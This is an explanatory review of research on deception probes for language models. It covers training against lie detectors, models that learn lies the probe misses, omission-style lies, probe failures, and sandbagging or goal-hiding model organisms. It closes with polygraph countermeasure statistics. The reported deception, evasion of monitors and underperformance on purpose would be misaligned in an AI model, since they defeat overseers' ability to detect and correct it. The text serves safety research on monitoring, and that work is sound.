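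The experiment imitates a company that pays people to compare a model's answers. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth unless they know it is a lie. Expert reviewers recognise lies but cost too much to read everything. The company therefore trains a probe to detect lies, using a small share of the examples, and sends the experts only the answers the probe flags. Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of reviewer with fixed rewards of 2 for a lie the probe misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it catches.

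They used these rewards to choose between the two answers, with some randomness. An undetected lie was chosen over the truth about 73 per cent of the time, and a detected lie about 12 per cent. (The paper gives 5 per cent for the detected lie, but its formula yields 12.) They then trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on the choices.

### When should lying pay?

Let t be the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. A model that tells ordinary lies gets −1 for the share t and 2 for the rest, so

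average reward for lying = 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth always earns a reward of 1, so lying should earn more on average only if 2 − 3t is greater than 1, which means that t must be below one third. Cundy and Gleave use the same average to compare ways of using expert time, but this break-even point is a separate calculation based on their rewards.

The models lied more often than the calculation suggests. With one training method, more than 85 per cent of answers were deceptive when t was below about 0.7. In one run the detector caught 57 per cent of ordinary lies, so an ordinary lie would have earned 0.29 on average (2 − 3 × 0.57), yet 93 per cent of the trained model's answers were lies. Randomness in the choices doesn't explain this, because the truthful answer should still have won about 62 per cent of the comparisons at that detection rate.

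The calculation fails because t is the detection rate for the lies in the original examples, and the trained model no longer tells lies like those. Suppose the detector flags only 5 per cent of its new lies. Their average reward is 2 − 3 × 0.05 = 1.85, nearly twice the reward for the truth. The break-even detection rate is still one third, but it applies to the lies the model learns to tell, and the developer can't measure the rate for those in advance.

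### What kept the models honest?

The same training method produced mostly honest models when the detectors caught more than 90 per cent of ordinary lies. One model trained with a detector that caught 95 per cent lied in 8 per cent of its answers, compared with about 22 per cent for Llama before this training.

A likely reason is that good detectors leave the model few successful lies to learn from. Of the 58,500 lies in the training data, a detector that catches 57 per cent misses about 25,000, while one that catches 95 per cent misses about 2,900. The model learns about the missed lies only through a reward model, a second model that predicts the reviewers' choices and grades new answers. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more exact information about the rewards, keeping the trained model honest required a better detector. A detection rate of 90 per cent may therefore be too low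 for developers with stronger reward models.

Deception also depended on exploration, meaning whether the model tries out new answers during training. The very deceptive models came from GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those with the highest grades. If one of those answers is a lie that the reward model scores highly, the model learns to produce more like it. Another method, DPO, learns only from existing answers and produced less than 25 per cent deception at realistic detection rates. Developers may be reluctant to give up exploration, though, because methods that use it generally train better models.

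The third influence was a penalty for moving away from a reference model, an earlier version that was mostly honest. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a very weak one led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of answers. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught 90 per cent of lies. This approach also depends on having an honest reference model. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of leading models, who tend to use weak penalties, would accept one strong enough.

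### Did the models change their wording or their activations?

Cundy and Gleave gave each of the trained model's answers to the original Llama, and the detector scored the original Llama's activations rather than the trained model's. Changes inside the trained model could therefore affect the score only by changing the text. The study shows evasion through wording, much like the rewritten statements that fooled text classifiers, and is not evidence of obfuscated activations.

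Nearly all the answers from the model trained with the 57 per cent detector scored below the threshold, but many still scored well above honest answers, like many of the rewritten statements. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also produced more false positives.

Models trained against a probe can continue the unwanted behaviour while the probe stops detecting it, as happened with fixed probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

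### Larger models and unprompted lies

In the follow-up *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used the same rewards on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave were co-authors, so this is not an independent replication. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of ordinary lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34 per cent in the smallest model to 14 per cent in the largest. The researchers counted undetected lies at a fixed threshold that was harder to trigger than the one used in training. They also fitted new probes to the activations of two of the trained models, and the results barely changed.

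This is encouraging, since one might expect larger models to be better at exploiting the detector. But the researchers trained the largest model only once, and the trend was weaker with less accurate detectors.

The follow-up also suggests that the first study undercounted lies. Both studies used GPT-4o to judge which answers were deceptive, but Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it stricter instructions. On 200 answers from a model trained with a 70 per cent detector, GPT-4o judged 57.5 per cent deceptive under the old instructions and 74 per cent under the new ones. A person reviewed the 33 disputed answers without seeing either verdict and agreed with the new one on 28. Many of the trained model's lies were omissions. When asked whether a museum's collection was ready for a gala, for instance, it described the other exhibits but left out that a prized vase was probably a fake.

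The results from the different instructions were closer for the original model, at 23.5 and 30 per cent. Training had therefore made the lies harder to recognise for a judge that was not used in the training.

The detector also had a weakness that did not depend on training. Most of the deceptive answers used to test it came from models instructed to deceive, and it separated these from truthful answers almost perfectly. When models deceived without such instructions, it flagged only 9 per cent of the lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2 per cent of those from a 70-billion-parameter one. At those rates 2 − 3t is 1.73 and 1.94, so these lies would have been rewarded from the start. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the lies were subtle and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer.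 But a developer who measures t on instructed lies could still badly misjudge the incentive to lie.

### The case for using detectors in training

Developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, such as whether a reviewer likes an answer. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internal signals. Some goals may be easier to specify with internal signals, such as that a model should not behave well only because it detects that someone is watching. Nanda argues that researchers should find out whether such training works, but he is unsure whether developers should use it on leading models.

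The best evidence that training against a lie detector can work comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. The researchers refitted their probes after every update to the model, to keep up with changes in its activations. On 100 questions from the MASK benchmark, the honesty of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe's design. The model did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. New probes fitted after training could still detect instructed lies, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99.

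Nanda had guessed that regularly refitting a probe would be riskier than using a fixed one, because the model might end up with activations that no simple probe could read. This did not happen here, though longer or stronger training might still cause it. The honesty figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same 100 questions to measure honesty and to choose which version of the model to report.

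A model can also get a low probe score without giving a good answer. In a parallel experiment with probes for harmful content, a model asked for a tutorial on making a bomb replied with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". That is safer than complying, but worse than a plain refusal. In the honesty experiment, however, the model's answers stayed relevant and coherent.

### The case against

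*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two well-known warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training against such detectors "the most forbidden technique" and urged developers to train only on a model's final output.

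*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, turns the first warning into a calculation. It divides the models that a developer might end up with into honest ones, deceptive ones that the detector catches and deceptive ones that it misses. In the post's example their chances are 30, 60 and 10 per cent. Training removes the second group, and the question is where its 60 per cent goes. The first two outcomes in this table follow the post's formula, and the third is an added worst case:

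| | Honest | Deceptive, caught | Deceptive, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Training favours neither remaining group | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Training triples the ratio of honest to missed | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Every caught model learns to evade | 30% | 0% | 70% |

Training in the second row makes an honest model much more likely, but it also makes an undetected deceptive one more likely. To keep the latter from rising, training has to multiply the ratio of honest to missed models by at least

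1 + (chance of caught ÷ chance of honest) = 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3

The required multiple grows with the share of models the detector catches, so a developer who finds a lot of deception should be more cautious about training it away. Nobody yet knows how to measure the multiple reliably. The post suggests training against some detectors and testing with unrelated ones, but one person who replied doubts that enough unrelated detectors exist.

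The second row also shows what a developer would get by discarding every model the detector catches and starting again. Training against the detector improves on this only if it favours honesty over evasion, though it may still be much cheaper.

### Keeping a detector in reserve

Another forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues for discarding models that fail a misalignment test rather than training against the test. Suppose only 10 per cent of a developer's training methods produce a well-behaved model, and the test passes 90 per cent of good models and 10 per cent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 good ones and 90 bad ones pass. If the developer uses the test only at the end and discards the failures, a model that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being good. If the developer trains against the test instead, and bad models can easily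 learn to pass, the chance may stay at 10 per cent.

This approach helps, but only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. That could be prohibitively expensive for a leading model. The example also assumes that each new method has an independent chance of success. If they all fail for the same reason, starting again won't help. A developer who keeps adjusting the methods until something passes is also gradually fitting them to the test, although the post argues that this does far less damage than training on it directly.

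A company could train a model against one detector and reserve another to check whether the model has adapted, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. The reserved detector is most useful if it relies on different evidence, because a second probe built from the same examples may miss the same lies. The word-counting classifier and the people rating detail relied on different evidence when they were tested on rewritten stories. The reserve should also include checks of the model's behaviour. Zhou and Tao (2026) argue in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that a low monitor score during training does not establish that the behaviour has changed.

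Nanda doubts that holding lie detectors in reserve is worth much today, since he doesn't trust any of the existing ones for models. That weakens the case for protecting any particular probe, but it doesn't make training on all of them safe. A better way of reading activations would be of little use if training had already made the activations unreadable.

Companies also have to keep any signal they reserve for testing out of training. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the safety organisation Redwood Research warns that a company can easily train by mistake against a signal it meant to hold back, in this case a model's written reasoning, and then trust misleading safety tests. However, when OpenAI investigated a similar mistake of its own, it found that a measure of how well its models' reasoning could be monitored had stayed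 fairly constant. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood calls this moderately strong evidence that the mistake did no important damage.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company expected most misaligned behaviour to show signs during training and be either penalised or detected by monitors. Because it did not expect this to happen every time, it also assessed the finished model and monitored its use, which can reveal problems that left no sign in training.

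## Does a failing probe show that a model is hiding something?

A probe can miss a model's lies because of a fault in the test, even if the model has not learned to hide them. The probe may have learned to detect something other than deception, the text may be in an unfamiliar style, or the model's activations may have shifted for unrelated reasons. Training against a detector can also leave a model whose lies the detector misses, so a probe's failure does not by itself show whether the model has adapted to the test.

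An ordinary flaw in the training examples can make a probe score far below chance, as Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Such a score is the most tempting to read as a sign that the model is hiding something, because it can look as if the model has reversed true and false.

### The ally and the rival

In Jayabahu's experiment, a language model's instructions state a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters under a code that changes on every trial, so no letter always means 1.

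The probe tries to read the secret bit from the model's activations just before the answer. A monitor could then compare the probe's reading with the answer, and a mismatch would reveal a lie. Suppose a researcher trains the probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. These four trials, with invented scores, show the problem:

| User | Secret bit | Required answer | Score if the probe reads the bit | Score if the probe reads the required answer |
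|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With allies, the bit and the required answer are identical, so a probe trained on those trials could learn either one and still pass a test on new ally trials. With rivals, the required answer is the opposite of the bit. A probe that reads the bit then has an AUROC of 1 for the bit, while one that reads the required answer has an AUROC of 0 because it gives higher scores when the bit is 0.

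A real probe may fall anywhere in between. Suppose it ranks 30 of every 100 pairs of rival trials correctly by the secret bit. The required answer is always the opposite of the bit, so the probe ranks the other 70 pairs correctly by the required answer. Its two AUROCs are therefore 0.30 and 0.70. They always add up to 1 because the labels are opposites, whatever is happening inside the model.

Jayabahu rewarded Google's Gemma 2 9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe's AUROC for the secret bit on rival trials averaged 0.006 across three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model had not erased the truth, even though the first probe failed. The 0.006 is itself evidence of this, because reversing the first probe's ranking would give 0.994.

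Ally-trained probes do not always fail like this. In the models where they failed at the final layer, they often worked at earlier layers. They also scored 0.815 and 0.969 at the final layer of two models that gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. Neither the rate of lying nor the model's confidence in its answers reliably predicted whether a probe would fail.

The experiment used only one simple game with one-letter answers, and the instructions stated the bit, so the successful probe may have detected information retained from the prompt. That probe also had about twice as many training examples (700 versus 350), including labelled rival trials, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. A developer who hasn't yet caught a model lying won't have such labelled examples.

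Jayabahu also tried a harder version, in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In one model, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. This suggests that the probe read something the model had computed, but no model lied reliably in this version. Reading the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu pushed the lying Gemma model's activations along the probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

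The experiment therefore shows that a very low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is hiding something. Jayabahu doesn't claim that earlier probe failures had this cause, and the experiment doesn't show that they did.

### Did the model change, or the probe?

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or version of a model and then compare the scores. Jayabahu tested this practice on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals and keeping the model's weights fixed. On rival trials, a single probe fitted on one reference wording and then frozen had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. Probes refitted for each wording had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, a spread that could be mistaken for the model hiding the bit under some wordings.

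For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes were both perfectly accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The activations were identical, so the difference must have come from the probes. The model's behaviour does not explain the low score either, because under another wording the model lied to rivals equally often, about 80 per cent of the time, and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

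A frozen probe sometimes performs worse than a refitted one. When Jayabahu applied a frozen probe from the stated-bit game to the queue version, it scored 0.282 on one model, while a refitted probe scored 1.000. A researcher who reports only one of these scores could mistake a problem with the probe for a change in the model.

### Truth or obedience?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar confusions in many published probes. They had models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was faked. They counted these statements as lies because they contradict what the ordinary assistant says, although Smith and colleagues question whether playing a role is deception at all.

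Most of the probes seemed to work when the false answers came with the character's instructions and the true ones with ordinary instructions. But a probe could separate these answers by detecting the character, so the researchers put both kinds of answer after the character's instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC then fell from 0.862 to 0.438 for a probe trained on paired instructions and from 0.901 to 0.328 for a "Did you lie?" probe.

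Another of their tests compares false answers that follow instructions with true answers that break them. For example, a model told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets replies either "[11]" or "(13)". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test, and the exception scored 0 on a different one. In ordinary training data, a false answer usually also breaks the rule that the model should be honest, so a probe can learn to detect disobedience instead of falsehood.

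The researchers then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to answer falsely. It scored 1.000 on the obedience test, which is unsurprising because they had designed the training data to remove that confusion. Its score of 0.976 on the characters' answers is better evidence that the earlier probes had learned the wrong thing.

### A change of style

Style can cause problems even for a probe that works almost perfectly on the data it was designed for. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained probes to distinguish the two, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar then added an instruction to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a robot or a five-year-old.

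The average AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.76 on the three smaller models and to 0.485, about chance, on the largest (27 billion parameters). Kumar attributes the drop to the probes' reliance on incidental differences in style between honest and false answers. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes those differences. On this account, a probe can fail on a model that is talking like a pirate even if the model isn't trying to evade it.

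Training on more varied text seemed to solve the problem. Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four, where they scored 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the largest. However, the new probe for the largest model also read a different layer. These are the averages for that model on the same four unseen styles:

| Training data | Layer | AUROC |
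|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers only | 34 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

If the layer explains the difference between the first two rows, as Kumar says, then changing the layer accounts for 0.436 of the 0.498 improvement, and the varied training for only 0.062. This weakens Kumar's conclusion that the collapse was entirely due to narrow training data. But it isn't evidence that the model was hiding something, since the plain probe could find most of the signal a few layers later.

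### The instruction to deceive

Kumar's results raise a more basic doubt about what the probes detect. Between 29 and 41 per cent of the answers labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probes scored these failed lies just like the successful ones. On the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for failed ones. (The check was crude: it counted a reply that mentioned "World War II" as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII".)

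The probes may therefore have detected the instruction to deceive. Ordinary tests seldom reveal this, because the instruction and the lie usually occur together. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when half the examples have each instruction:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to lie]

In Kumar's data, the largest model lied successfully about 62 per cent of the time when told to. If half the instructions were to lie, and the model never lied when told to be honest, its behaviour matched its instructions in ½ × (1 + 0.62) = 81 per cent of cases. Only the other 19 per cent can show whether a probe has learned to detect the instruction or the lie, and a model that always obeyed would produce no such cases.

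Natarajan and colleagues interpret probes trained on paired instructions more favourably, as detectors of the intent to deceive. Kumar's results don't rule this out, because a model could intend to lie but fail, though Kumar thinks the results fit better with probes that detect the instruction. Testing the probes on lies that nobody asked for would be a better way to distinguish the two interpretations.

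If a polygraph measures fear, a guilty person who isn't afraid can pass without using any countermeasure. A P300 test can likewise miss a culprit who never noticed the detail being tested. Similarly, a probe that detects instructions to deceive could miss a model that lies without being told to, even if the model does nothing to hide the lie.

The comparison with people is limited. Some tests of people assume that lying takes extra mental effort, and a probe might detect something similar. Kumar used the model's uncertainty about its next word as a rough equivalent. Removing this from the activations reduced the probes' AUROCs by no more than 0.004.

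### Activations that move for other reasons

A probe can also stop working because the model has changed since the probe was trained. The two-activation probe from the first section, with w = (2, −1) and b = −4, gives a deceptive response of (3, 1) a score of 1 and an honest one of (2, 1) a score of −1. If further training happens to swap the two activations, the deceptive response becomes (1, 3) and scores −5, while the honest one becomes (1, 2) and scores −4. The probe now scores the honest response higher, but a new probe with w = (−1, 2) and the same b would restore the original scores.

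Real updates have similar effects. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) kept probes for things such as harmful requests and personal information unchanged while updating the models in routine ways. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases after further training for ordinary purposes, but in only 1 to 3 per cent after compression, which stores the weights less precisely. In a sample of cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the loss. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between further training and compression. Duan tested only two small models and no deception probes, but there is no obvious reason deception probes would be unaffected.

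Activations can also shift within one conversation, with no change to the weights. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, false answers about chakras scored as more factual along this direction than true ones, while scores for answers to general science questions changed little.

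Gemma had not written that conversation, so the shift can't have been part of a plan to hide anything. When the researchers replayed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects. The researchers tested only a few conversations, but these suggest that the role a model is playing can reverse a probe's result.

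If a retrained probe succeeds, the information is still in the model, but this doesn't show whether the old probe failed because of such a shift or because of evasion. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that a new probe could still separate harmful from harmless answers even after a model was trained against a fixed probe.

### When there may be no lie to find

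Sometimes a probe gives a low score because the model doesn't believe it is saying anything false. The probe itself may also be flawed. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations and tested them on eight model organisms that deny having a hidden goal. Seven came from the UK AI Security Institute's study, where probes had done poorly. The new probes had AUROCs above 0.9 on five of the eight, which suggests that at least some of the earlier misses were due to flaws in the probes.

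The probes did worst on a model trained to underperform at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. The researchers suspected that the model did not believe it had this goal when it denied having it. When they put an example of its underperformance into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the example also made the denial contradict something in the conversation, and the probes had learned from lies of that kind.

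Another organism steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with users of a free service. The probe caught 94 per cent of its denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. Perhaps the model "believes" it has the goal only when it serves business customers. But researchers could explain away any failure of the probe by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying, so they need evidence of its beliefs that doesn't come from the probe.

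### Checks to make before inferring concealment

A researcher who suspects concealment should first rule out these other explanations:

- Establish that the model lied, using its behaviour in other situations as evidence of what it believes.
- Test the probe where deception and the things that usually accompany it come apart, as in failed lies, unprompted lies and true answers that break an instruction.
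- Vary the style and the layer, and also compare identical texts. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two organisms that denied the same goal, one falsely and one truthfully. Their probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 3 per cent of the true ones. Wording can't explain this, though the organisms' training also differed.
- Report the original probe alongside a new one trained on labelled examples of the lies it missed.
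- Compare models that behave alike. Jayabahu's ally-trained probe scored 0.000 on a Llama model trained to lie and at least 0.985 on one merely told to lie, as if training had hidden the truth. But the second model lied to rivals only 73.5 per cent of the time. In other model families, where both versions played the game perfectly, both scored 0.000.

These checks can't cover every confusion. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions, including the one on obedience, but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's instructions.

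They also leave open why the activations changed. To find out, a developer could train several pairs of models the same way, except that it would use the probe's outputs to train only one model in each pair. If the original probe fails equally often on both groups, its use in training probably isn't the cause. If it fails mainly on the models trained against it, and they still lie, they have adapted to the test. Outside researchers can rarely run this comparison on a leading model, because they would have to repeat its training.

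## What does a passed test mean when the subject may know the test?

An agency that tests an employee usually sees only the result and can't tell whether the employee used countermeasures. How much a pass should reassure the agency therefore depends on how common and how effective countermeasures are, which basic probability theory can quantify.

### What a pass does to the odds

Let s be the true positive rate for deceptive subjects who use no countermeasure, and k the rate for those who do. Let c be the share of deceptive subjects who use one, and f the false positive rate. Overall, the test then flags this share of deceptive subjects:

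s′ = (1 − c)s + ck

A deceptive subject passes with probability 1 − s′ and an honest one with probability 1 − f. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, a pass multiplies the odds that the subject is deceptive by

(1 − s′) / (1 − f)

Suppose s is 0.8, f is 0.16, and the police think a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent (odds of 1 to 1). If no guilty suspect uses countermeasures, the odds of guilt after a pass are 0.20/0.84, or 0.24 to 1, which is a 19 per cent chance. If every guilty suspect uses them and k is 0.5, about what the 1994 polygraph experiment found after training, the odds are 0.50/0.84, or 0.60 to 1, which is a 37 per cent chance.

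Countermeasures weaken the evidence from a failed test less than the evidence from a passed one. Failing multiplies the odds of guilt by s′/f, so the same countermeasures lower the chance that a suspect who fails is guilty only from 83 to 76 per cent.

If s′ equals f, deceptive and honest subjects pass equally often, and a pass carries no information. With the figures above, this would happen if four in five guilty suspects used a countermeasure that always worked. If s′ is below f, a pass is evidence of deception. For example, if every guilty suspect used a countermeasure that left k at 0.05, a pass would raise the chance of guilt from 50 to 53 per cent.

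Deception probes have tended to rate deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones even without any countermeasure, though the equivalent may sound far-fetched for the polygraph. Jayabahu cites a probe whose AUROC was 0.261 after training that never targeted the probe. Whenever AUROC is below 0.5, a probe flags honest answers more often than deceptive ones at some thresholds, so an auditor using one of those thresholds would be wrong to take a pass as reassurance.

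### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The figures of 0.8 and 0.16 come from an example in which the National Research Council imagined screening 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an AUROC of 0.90, which it thought was more than the polygraph could achieve in practice, and compared two thresholds:

| | Threshold that catches most spies | Threshold that spares most innocent people |
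|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies among those who pass | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

At the first threshold, about 200 innocent people fail for every spy who does. At the second, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A pass at the second threshold means very little, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from one in 1,000 to one in 1,245.

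Now suppose that all ten spies use countermeasures and that the first threshold catches only half of them. The proportion of spies among those who pass rises to about 1 in 1,680. That is still low, mostly because spies are rare, which the agency knew before it tested anyone. The agency should care more that it has missed five spies instead of two.

Officials at several agencies told the National Research Council that a person who passes is "cleared", and the council feared that this belief would lead agencies to relax other precautions. The agencies' figures suggested that their thresholds for passing were lenient. Of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations that the Department of Defense reported in 2001, only 3 per cent produced a significant response or substantive information. The FBI tested about 700 of its staff after discovering that one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, was a spy, and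 fewer than 1 per cent had results that it could not resolve.

If scores follow bell curves and the AUROC is 0.80, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of innocent people flags only about 13 per cent of spies. The council thought that if Hanssen had taken three such tests during his 15 years of spying, he would probably have done considerable damage before he failed one, even without countermeasures. If he had a 13 per cent chance of failing each test, independently of the others, his chance of passing all three would have been 0.87³, or about 66 per cent.

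### Why the answer should be a range

Researchers can estimate s and f in a laboratory, and k if they train some participants. They can't estimate c that way, because it depends on who takes the test in real life and what those people have learned. Agency officials told the National Research Council that countermeasures were becoming more common, but the Council warned against assuming that people use them as often when their careers are at stake as they do in experiments.

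A high c is a problem only when the countermeasures it includes are effective. Almost nine in ten guilty participants in the 2001 polygraph experiment tried countermeasures, but their improvised efforts didn't seem to help, so for them k was about the same as s.

This table gives the chance that a subject who passes is deceptive, starting from even odds and with s and f still at 0.8 and 0.16:

| Detection rate with countermeasures (k) | No deceivers use them | Half use them | All use them |
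|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19% | 23% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 29% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 37% | 49% |

The bottom row's assumption is plausible, since the older P300 test caught only two of 11 students who had learned to make secret responses. An examiner who knows nothing about a suspect's preparation should therefore report a range, something like "between 19 and 49 per cent". Other evidence may narrow it. A burglar who has never been coached probably belongs near the left of the table, and an officer of a foreign intelligence service near the right.

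The false positive rate may also change once subjects know about the test, because innocent people who try to help themselves may look more deceptive. If their efforts raised f from 0.16 to 0.25, with k at 0.5 and every guilty suspect using countermeasures, the chance of guilt after a pass would rise from 37 to 40 per cent, because fewer innocent people would pass.

### Two tests with the same weakness

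Two passes are more convincing than one if the tests err independently. Suppose a suspect has to pass two tests, each with the same s and f as before. Without countermeasures, a guilty suspect passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and an innocent one with probability 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71. Two passes therefore reduce a 50 per cent chance of guilt to about 5 per cent.

But suppose that every guilty suspect uses the same countermeasure, and that anyone who beats one test with it also beats the other:

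| All guilty suspects use countermeasures, k = 0.5 | Guilty suspects who pass | Innocent suspects who pass | Chance of guilt after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 50% | 84% | 37% |
| Two tests that fail independently | 25% | 71% | 26% |
| Two tests that the same action defeats | 50% | 71% | 41% |

In the last row, the second test catches no more guilty people but wrongly flags more innocent ones, so a suspect who passes both tests is more likely to be guilty than one who passed a single test. If the two tests also flagged the same innocent people, the second would change nothing. An analyst who multiplied the error rates as if the tests were independent would report a 26 per cent chance of guilt instead of 41 per cent.

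A second opinion on the same chart has a similar problem. The National Research Council points out that examiners who see each other's verdicts will agree more often, which makes the test look more reliable but probably makes the final decision less accurate.

The order of the tests matters too. Doctors often use a cheap test to decide who needs a more accurate one. Agencies use the polygraph in much the same way, and they don't normally investigate people who pass. A spy who can beat the polygraph therefore also avoids the investigation that might have caught him, even if the skills he used to pass would not have helped him there.

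### Goodhart's law and the weight of a pass

So far c has been a fixed number, but people have more reason to learn countermeasures when more depends on passing. The council observed that this incentive is greatest where a missed spy could do the most damage. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control what people do.

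*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this. People differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can do something else. An observer sees only the result. As the stakes rise, the result reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Showing the result to more observers can have the same effect, because a good result is then worth more. An agency that accepts another agency's polygraph results might therefore make them less informative for both.

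In a later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), Frankel and Kartik ask how much weight a decision-maker should give to such a measure. They write the observed score as

x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is the weight that the decision-maker gives to the score. In an invented example, a high score looks honest and m is 1. An honest applicant has a natural score of 5 and no gaming ability, while a spy has a natural score of 3 and a gaming ability of 4. If the agency ignores the score (β = 0), the spy has no reason to change it and it stays at 3. At a weight of 0.5 the spy's score rises to 5, the same as the honest applicant's. At a weight of 1 it rises to 7, and the spy looks like the better candidate.

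A decision-maker who ignored the score would learn nothing from it, so the best weight lies somewhere in between. Frankel and Kartik work out a case in which m is 1 and natural actions and gaming ability vary equally and independently. The squared errors below follow from their formula:

| How the decision-maker sets the weight | Weight (β) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
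| Uses data from before anyone had a reason to game it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps updating until the weight fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Chooses the best weight and sticks to it | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this case, trusting data from unaware subjects is no better than having no data. Updating helps a great deal, and deliberately giving the score too little weight helps a little more. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit but reduces gaming, which makes the score more informative. The lower weight is hard to keep to, because once people have responded to 0.59, the new data would justify a weight of about 0.74, and the decision-maker is tempted to raise it.

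A security agency that gives less weight to a passed test might keep investigating some of the people who pass. The Hamre Commission, which reviewed security at the US Department of Energy's laboratories, made a recommendation in this spirit. According to the National Research Council, it wanted less polygraph screening, along with changes in management and technology that would make spying harder to do and easier to notice. The extra controls would burden honest staff, but less screening would spare many of them a false accusation.

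### How well does the model fit deception tests?

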